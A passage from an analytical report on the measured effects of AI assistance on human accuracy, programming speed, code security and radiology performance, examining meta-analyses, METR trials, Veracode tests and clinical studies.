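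In other settings, people mostly err by relying on AI too little. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they accepted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but they mostly kept their own answer. The researchers' estimates imply that AI advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The average effect was positive because the AI was usually right.

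One proposed way to avoid the problem is to have the person and the AI answer separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Its advantage also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with giving advice, it was 10.4 points more accurate where the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate where the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, giving advice would be more accurate on any type of task where the AI is right less than about 53% of the time.

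### How the baseline changes the result

In the top row of the table for the analyst, the two effects have opposite signs. Opposite signs also appear in the largest review of experiments from before the spread of generative AI, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different outcomes, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

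| People with AI, compared with | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of people alone and AI alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse of people alone and AI alone | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

All four figures come from the same experiments. One could accurately report from them either that AI makes people substantially better at their work, or that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The right baseline depends on what else an organisation could do. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the alternative is a doctor without AI, so augmentation is the relevant measure. If the organisation is free to automate the task, it should also compare the pair with the AI alone.

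The augmentation figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

### What I-squared measures

Even if AI had the same effect in all 106 experiments, their results would differ by chance, because each has a limited number of participants. *I-squared* is the percentage of the variation between results that chance can't explain. It was 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences between the experiments.

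I-squared is a share, so it doesn't measure the size of those differences. If every experiment were very large, chance would produce almost no variation, and I-squared would be high even if the true effects were nearly identical. The estimated variance of the true effects does measure the size of the differences. For synergy it was 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect of −0.23. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive even though the average is negative. The raw results are similar, with 140 of 315 decision tasks scored by accuracy (44%) showing synergy.

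The same calculation for augmentation gives a standard deviation of about 0.63 around an average of 0.64, which implies that AI would make people perform worse in roughly one comparison in six. This is only an approximation, but it suggests that reversals from benefit to harm are fairly common in these studies, unlike in drug trials. It doesn't establish that the type of task causes them, because the experiments also used different people, AI systems and ways of scoring.

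### Decisions, creation and who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain the variation. Synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a set of options or give a number, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks, which accounted for only 34 of the 370 results, is not significantly different from zero.

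The relative strength of the person and the AI mattered more. Synergy was +0.46 where people were better than the AI alone, and −0.54 where the AI was better. The second group illustrates the baseline problem, because people in those experiments did much better with AI than without it (+0.74) but worse than the AI alone.

In one study, people classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the same study, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

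That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern. The analyst in the worked example accepts advice at the same rates throughout, yet she achieves synergy with an AI that is right 70% of the time and falls short of one that is right 90% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* also found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how well they used advice. However, it compared people within a task, and Malone's explanation is about differences between tasks.

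The bird example comes from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), in which 225 online workers classified birds, hotel reviews or satellite images. Each worker labelled 30 items without AI, with AI, or with AI and warnings about the kinds of items it often got wrong. The figures of 90% and 69% appear to come from the groups that received the warnings. AI advice alone didn't significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks.

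That overall result hid opposite effects on different items. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to be right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of five items from one difficult category and 20% of five from another. On all three tasks, AI advice made people more accurate on the ordinary items. But in the bird task, the category where the AI was right only 20% of the time was telling two species of woodpecker apart. People could do this well enough without AI, and its advice made them significantly worse at it.

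Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Augmentation was +0.53 and synergy was −0.35, with I-squared above 92% for both. Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, so the synergy figure comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the research. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

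The update found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This arrangement was too rare in the earlier review to support a conclusion, but one experiment there shows how it can work. An AI classified the images on which its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to a person, so nobody had to judge whether to accept the AI's advice. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

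### Whether people had a chance to learn

Negative synergy may partly reflect how researchers design their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. People in such a study have little chance to learn where the AI is reliable. In the bird experiment, the researchers also told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, when it was right on 73% of the items.

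Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Synergy was +0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make any answer more convincing, and feedback could teach people which explanations to believe. This would account for the 2024 review's finding that explanations made no difference on average.

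The evidence for this is still weak. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some experiments on AI advice give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer, which makes a low score in those experiments poor evidence of human bias.

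Feedback would also be less useful in much real work. A consultant may not learn for years whether a recommendation was right, and may never learn what would have happened under a different one.

### Why users can't see where the boundary lies

The analyst in the worked example loses accuracy because she trusts the AI equally on both kinds of task. If she knew that it was right only half the time on one of them, she could ignore it there and keep her 80% accuracy. But people tend to expect an AI to find the same things difficult as they do, which is an unreliable way to predict where it will fail. They may also be unable to tell from the answer itself, since the consultants' wrong recommendations were as well written as right ones.

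In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI fails at easy things. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams from written prompts, including one, three or five failures. Half the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A higher bid meant more willingness to rely on the AI.

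People relied on the AI less after seeing more errors, but the change was small. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the AI to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Participants had to write their own prompts, though, so doubts about their own ability may have affected the bids.

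The researchers had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones, by making the AI seem unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI, as measured by a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI reacted more strongly, and bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

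So people in this experiment responded to how often the AI failed, but not detectably to whether it failed on easy or hard tasks. The analyst needs to be able to avoid the AI on the kind of task it gets wrong, but the reported bids are averages over all the new diagrams, so they don't show whether people did this.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that how people respond to an uneven boundary depends on whether it matches their expectations and how clearly they can see it. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but this causes no trouble because everyone knows it. The pattern in the experiment was unusually clear because the failures depended on one visible feature, the complexity of the diagram, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. Ordinary users have to infer the boundary from scattered successes and failures on tasks that differ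 in many ways, often without learning which attempts succeeded.

Telling people where the AI fails can help, but only if they can do the task without it. In the bird experiment, warnings restored people's accuracy on the woodpeckers. In the hotel-review task, the same kind of warning made no significant difference on the reviews the AI usually got wrong. Participants were right only 55% of the time unaided, so they may not have trusted their own judgement enough to overrule the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong.

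## Programming: speed and security by type of task

Programmers usually find out quickly when AI-written code doesn't work, because the program crashes or gives the wrong result. But running a program doesn't show how long it would have taken to write without AI, or whether an attacker could break into it. Researchers have measured AI's effects on speed and security separately, and both seem to depend on the kind of programming.

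### The slowdown of early 2025

The programmers mentioned earlier who took 19% longer with AI were in a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (those whose code is public). On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

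Each developer listed tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

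The average time was 19% longer with AI allowed than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' predictions to adjust for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%, which may explain why they kept using it even though they were free not to.

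Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, unclear or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. The five were the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, the projects' size and complexity, the AI's unreliable output, and its lack of access to the developers' unwritten knowledge. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

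Before the coin flip, developers rated their experience with each type of task. AI slowed them down more on types of task they knew well, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer, new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps of saving or sharing code), estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, saw no way for an AI agent to do better. This fits the general pattern that skilled people have less to gain from advice and more to lose from it. However, the researchers collected these ratings for only the later half of the tasks, and they warn that the trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably. It remains unclear whether AI saved time on the unfamiliar tasks.

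### Tasks that developers withheld

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out long tasks on their own. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but describes them as unreliable.

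| Experiment | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so AI could have made no difference to either group or slowed it down a little. The change from +19% to −18% is hard to explain by chance alone. But six of the original developers didn't return, and METR paid those who did $50 an hour instead of $150, so better AI may not be the only reason for the change.

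METR's main concern is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people who expected the most from AI. The cut in participants' pay probably made this worse.

The experiment was also missing some tasks. Participating developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing that a coin flip might force them to do any of those tasks without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks for this reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20, so the experiment was losing tasks for which AI would cut the time by 90%.

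An experiment can understate AI's average time savings if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30. The average saving per task is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 21.5%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with large savings, the experiment covers 85 tasks and the average falls to (70 × 5 + 15 × 60) / 85 = 14.7%. If the developer withholds all 30, the average is 5%. An analyst could give extra weight to the 15 tasks with large savings that remain when half are withheld, but can't do this when all 30 are missing.

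Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they had submitted and then had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers. It also doubts the recorded times of people who ran several agents at once, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. If project size and maturity explain the slowdown in the first trial, AI should have saved these developers more time than it saved the returning ones, but the estimates suggest it saved them less. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the intervals overlap so much and the two groups may have withheld different tasks.

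TFD (2026), an independent blogger, used METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to look for differences between types of task. AI sped up work by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on all the others. The overall speedup was 6%, which is so close to 5% that the others must make up most of the tasks.

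The speedup was larger where developers expected one, as METR's account of the missing tasks would predict. But TFD chose its one-hour cut-off after experimenting with the data and preferred one that gave a larger difference, which tends to exaggerate differences between groups. TFD also gives no margin of error. In addition, TFD measures the expected saving in minutes, and AI can't save an hour on a 50-minute task. The first group therefore contains only longer tasks, and AI may have helped more with those. Comparing the expected saving as a percentage of each task's length would separate the two explanations.

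### Tasks that people do because of AI

Developers in the second experiment also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones better suited to agents. This *task substitution* makes the question "how much faster does AI make you?" ambiguous. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three answers: the time saved on the tasks people used to do, the time saved on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

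In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write a document or make a code change. Without AI, the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change but makes no difference to documents. The original day's work now takes six hours, so the engineer is 8/6 times as fast on the old tasks, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, and now produces four documents and eight code changes. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the engineer is 12/8 times as fast on the new tasks, a gain of 50%.

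The gain in value lies between these figures, and its size depends on how well extra code changes make up for having no extra documents. METR illustrates this by defining value as the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%. The three answers differ more when AI has a larger effect on one activity, as in a second example where a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

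| Measure | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The order of the three depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them, so the order could differ in practice. METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and it is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. For example, a researcher might have an AI build an interactive display of some data when a simple chart would have done almost as well.

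Substitution may partly explain why survey estimates are so large. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group it looked at, perhaps because they knew how much the developers in the first trial had overestimated the time they saved. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions. It could inspect the work of only two of them, and it is confident that both had overstated their gains.

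Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked at finished work instead. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days they contributed, contributors produced work estimated to need more than 24 hours without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier, based on only 101 days of work, and 1% in the last quarter of 2025. The models agreed well on which changes were larger but not on how long they would take. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI these engineers would have built less or built something else.

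Giving everyone the same task prevents both withholding and substitution. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This shows a large gain between model generations, but the pilot had no group without AI. It also covered a single task with an easily measured goal, so the figure may not apply to work such as designing a new feature.

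Even an accurate estimate of AI's effect on writing code may not apply to the rest of a programmer's job. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With AI agents, the main obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's first trial would have missed some of this extra work, because it recorded the time spent by the code's author, including on revisions, but not the reviewer's time.

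### What a security pass rate averages

The most widely quoted figures on the security of AI-written code come from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in software. The summer edition of its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, meaning that models wrote code with a known kind of flaw in the other 44% of tasks. The pass rate in the first report was almost the same, at 55%.

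The test has 80 tasks. In each, a model has to fill in the missing part of a function by following a comment that describes what the code should do. There is a secure way and an insecure way to do it, and the instructions don't mention security. Veracode then checks the result with its own scanner. A quarter of the tasks test for each of four weaknesses:

- Insecure cryptography means protecting data with a method that attackers know how to break.
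- SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a database by typing them into a field meant for ordinary text.
- Cross-site scripting lets an attacker place code in a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers.
- Log injection lets an attacker insert false entries into a program's record of its own activity.

The pass rates for these weaknesses fall into two widely separated pairs, and the overall rate isn't close to any of them. The table gives these rates, followed by the overall rate under Veracode's mix of tasks and two hypothetical mixes.

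| Weakness | Pass rate | Share in Veracode's test | Share in mostly database work | Share in mostly web pages and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 86.7% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| SQL injection | 82.5% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15.4% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Log injection | 12.4% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall pass rate** | | **49%** | **69%** | **28%** |

Weighted by Veracode's own mix, the four rates average 49%, below the headline 56%. The headline figure averages the 11 newest models, while the rates by weakness appear to cover all the models tested since 2023, including older and weaker ones. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two pairs of rates, though. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) had a headline figure of 55% and almost identical rates by weakness.

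Veracode says the gap exists because avoiding the first two weaknesses depends on a local choice in the code. For example, a standard way of writing database queries prevents SQL injection whatever data the program receives, so a model can learn to use it every time. Avoiding the other two may depend on whether a piece of text came from a user, which the single function given to the model often doesn't show. Veracode concludes that these failures are a limitation of how models are built and that more training data won't solve them.

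Its own results give reason to doubt this. A model that passed every task on cryptography and SQL injection and failed every task on cross-site scripting and log injection would score 50%, and six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%. But the best of them, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. Even if it passed every task on the first two weaknesses, it must have passed at least 36% of the tasks on the other two (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 36 = 68), which is more than twice the average rate for either. An earlier model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 72%, which requires at least 44%. So some models often choose the secure option on these tasks even when they see only one function. The test also leaves out agents that can read the rest of a project, and it covers no model released since the summer.

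Veracode has a commercial interest in bad results because it sells a product that finds these flaws. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the company both designed the tasks and graded the answers with its own scanner. It chose weaknesses that it says the scanner detects very accurately, so it didn't review the results by hand. If the scanner regularly misjudged one kind of flaw, every model would appear to fail on it. The overall rate also counts each flaw equally, although an attacker who can send commands to a customer database can usually do much more damage than one who can add false lines to a log.

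Other people tend to omit these details when they cite the figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), for instance, cites a finding that 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests, which matches Veracode's first report, but doesn't mention any differences between weaknesses. Every task in Veracode's test offers a chance to introduce one of four flaws, while much ordinary code does not, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to all AI-written code, though readers could easily conclude that it does.

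### Security with and without an assistant

Veracode's test, like the office benchmarks, covers models working alone, so its pass rates aren't effects of AI assistance. User studies measure those effects more directly by comparing people with an assistant to people without one.

In the best-known early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Stanford University gave five short programming tasks to 47 people, most of them students. All of them could use the internet, and 33 also had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The researchers judged whether each solution was secure.

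| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message, to prove who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Convert a number to text in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on the first four tasks and slightly more often on the last, a C task. The evidence that the effect reverses there is weak. Only 14 people worked without AI, so each accounts for 7 percentage points, and the 14% on the C task is two people. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect on the C task could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.25). None of the effects on the other four tasks was statistically significant after correction for testing several tasks. The pooled effect had a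 p-value of 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05, although the paper's abstract says that people with AI wrote "significantly less secure code".

The C task may have been different because people used less of the assistant's output, which gave it less chance to introduce flaws. The assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go instead of C, and nobody copied its code directly into their solution. Some participants also solved an easier version of the task, for example by leaving out the commas required in the number, which gave them fewer opportunities to make a security mistake.

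On the database task, 36% of people with AI left their code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% without it. Perry and colleagues trace this to the assistant, which often built queries by joining pieces of text. Current models avoid SQL injection in more than 80% of Veracode's tasks and do even better on cryptography, another area where the Stanford participants did worse with AI. The harm on both tasks has probably shrunk since 2022, and AI might now help with them. Someone would have to repeat the user study to find out, because Veracode's test doesn't measure what people do with the code they get.

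A more recent study is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026). A security API is a ready-made set of functions for tasks such as encrypting a connection, and programmers often use it incorrectly. The researchers hired 44 professional developers to do two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. They randomly assigned which task each developer did with Copilot, so 22 developers did each task with Copilot and 22 did it without.

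The simpler task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone produced working code, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to let an application read a user's Gmail account through Google's version of OAuth, a system that grants access without sharing a password. On this task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced working code (91%), compared with 10 of the 22 without it (45%), and the average time was 23 minutes instead of 62. Copilot therefore made no difference to the share of people who produced working code on the first task, but doubled it on the second. Averaging the two tasks gives a gain of 23 percentage points, which overstates the effect on the first and understates it on the second.

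None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the simpler task, no program checked that the name on the server's security certificate matched the server, and most allowed outdated encryption (18 of 22 with Copilot and 19 of 22 without). Because both groups scored zero, the share of fully secure programs can't show whether Copilot made security worse. Counting each kind of mistake separately is more informative, and when Mousavi and colleagues did this, they found only small differences in Copilot's favour, which could be due to chance.

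On the harder task, even this comparison is not between random groups. Developers were assigned at random, but the researchers checked security only in programs that worked or needed minor changes to work. More people reached that point with Copilot, so the programs they checked probably include some by weaker developers who would have failed without it. The study found that Copilot made little difference to the security of a working program, but more programs worked with it. If a company puts every working program into use, then at these rates Copilot would double the number of insecure programs as well as the number of working ones.

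Asking Copilot for a security check helped with some mistakes and not others. The researchers added a request to improve the code according to good security practice to the saved chats of 38 participants. On the simpler task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the cases where the code failed to check the server's name. On the harder task, it neither fixed nor mentioned several of the flaws, including missing protections against forged requests and stolen authorisation codes. Only two participants had deliberately raised security with Copilot themselves, although the researchers had told everyone that they would assess security.

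Two earlier user studies that Mousavi and colleagues review also give mixed results. In one, 58 students wrote a small program in C, and AI increased critical security flaws by at most 10%. In the other, 25 people worked on two C problems, and Copilot improved security only on the more complex one. Together, the user studies don't support a general claim that AI assistants make code either more or less secure. They cover about a dozen tasks, mostly with models that are now several generations old.

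### Flaws by programming language on GitHub

Published code covers a much wider range of tasks than any experiment. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe (2025, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for files in which a comment credited an AI tool. More than 90% of the files credited ChatGPT. They ran an automatic scanner on 7,703 files and found no recognised security weakness in 87.9% of them. Depending on the tool, 16% to 18.5% of Python files had at least one weakness, compared with about 9% of JavaScript files and 2.5% to 7% of files in TypeScript, a closely related language to JavaScript.

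These figures cover flaws the scanner found in files that people had labelled as AI-written. The study didn't compare these files with code that people wrote alone, so it can't show whether AI caused the flaws. The figures also don't show that AI is worse at Python than at JavaScript. People use the two languages for different purposes, and a short calculation has less room for security flaws than a program that handles passwords or uploaded files. Programmers who add a comment crediting ChatGPT may also differ from the many who don't, for example by being less experienced or more careful.

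In Veracode's test, by contrast, Python has the highest pass rate of the four languages, at 63%, ahead of C# at 58%, JavaScript at 57% and Java at 30%. Each language has the same number of tasks for each of the same four weaknesses, so the kind of work varies less between languages than in the GitHub scan, which covers whatever people wrote and looks for many more kinds of weakness. The scan could therefore find more flaws in Python even if models write safer Python than JavaScript for the same task.

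## Clinical work: effects by condition, case and urgency

Doctors looking for a disease can miss it or see it where it isn't. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom a doctor or test correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom they correctly clear. Researchers report the two separately because most people who attend screening are healthy. If 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a doctor who clears everybody is right 99% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

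Sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the disease, so it can hide missed cases in a rare but dangerous group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cancers grow slowly and 100 are aggressive, and radiologists find 80% of each kind. With AI, they find 84% of the slow cancers but only 50% of the aggressive ones. They now find 756 + 50 = 806 cancers instead of 800, so overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 80.6%, even though they miss 30 more aggressive cancers.

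### Computer prompts on mammograms

One possible case of hidden harm in medicine dates from long before generative AI. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-analysed a 2004 study of a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In that study, 50 professionals, most of them radiologists, each read the same 180 mammograms twice, once with the program's marks and once without. Sixty of the mammograms came from women with cancer, including 20 whose cancer had been missed at screening. The original researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity, and no evidence that the program affected better and worse readers differently.

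In the re-analysis, Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by difficulty and the readers by skill. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the program, and a reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who finds 80% of cancers and correctly clears 80% of healthy women scores 0.6, and one who guesses scores zero. They then modelled how likely a reader of a given skill was to spot a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the program's marks, and used the results to decide where to divide each group.

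| Share of cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, without the program | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| 6 most skilled readers, without the program | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| The program alone | 82.2% | 26.7% |

With the program, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

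Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that gains and losses cancelled out in the original study, but these two effects alone would not have cancelled out. The gain applies to 1,980 readings (44 × 45), or about 32 more cancers spotted. The loss applies to 90 readings (6 × 15), or about 13 fewer. If the program had no effect on the other 930 readings, overall sensitivity would have risen by 0.6 points, which the original study could easily have missed. The less skilled readers may also have missed more of the difficult cancers when using the program, since an earlier analysis by the same team suggested that it lowered sensitivity on difficult cases in general.

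One explanation for the harm is that the program missed the same cancers as people did. It correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, and a reader who sees no mark may take that as a sign that nothing is wrong. Another study, described in the trade publication Patient Care, fits this explanation. Computer assistance barely changed readers' sensitivity for cancers the computer had marked (from 82.7% to 83.1%), but lowered it from 37.4% to 30.1% for cancers the computer hadn't marked. However, when Povyakalo and colleagues examined marked and unmarked cancers separately in the re-analysis, they found no significant effect for the six most skilled readers on either group.

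The loss among the best readers may also be partly regression to the mean, because Povyakalo and colleagues used the same unaided readings to identify the best readers and to measure how much worse they did with the program. The six best readers found 40.4% of the difficult cancers unaided and the others found 29.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If that difference was only luck, the six would probably have found about 29% on a second reading even without the program, which would explain 11 of the 14.5 points they lost. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, so some correlation is still fairly likely. The re-analysis is good evidence that an average showing no effect needs a closer look, but weaker evidence that such programs harm the best readers in particular.

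### Chest X-rays, by radiologist and by finding

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a broken rib or fluid around the lungs. Of these, 107 read 60 cases each, half with AI. The other 33 read each of their 60 cases both with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The AI showed its estimated probability for every finding. Yu and colleagues treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as correct, and measured error as the distance from that average on a scale from 0 to 100.

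AI reduced the error of some radiologists by up to 1.4 points and increased that of others by up to 1.3, after an adjustment that keeps chance from exaggerating the spread. Without AI, their errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The effects varied much more when radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse. Averaged over all the findings, AI raised every radiologist's sensitivity, by between 1.9 and 11.8 points, while the change in specificity ranged from −4.0 to +3.1 points. The radiologists who did worse with AI therefore probably did so because they raised more false alarms.

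Yu and colleagues found that the factors expected to matter (years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools) did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. When they combined all three into one forecast, the radiologists forecast to benefit less gained 0.09 points on average, and those forecast to benefit more gained 0.07. Both confidence intervals run from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the study could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point.

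Radiologists' skill without AI was no better at predicting how much they benefited from it, once Yu and colleagues accounted for chance. Each additional point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.36 points more benefit when they measured both on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each (split sampling). The mammogram re-analysis did not use split sampling.

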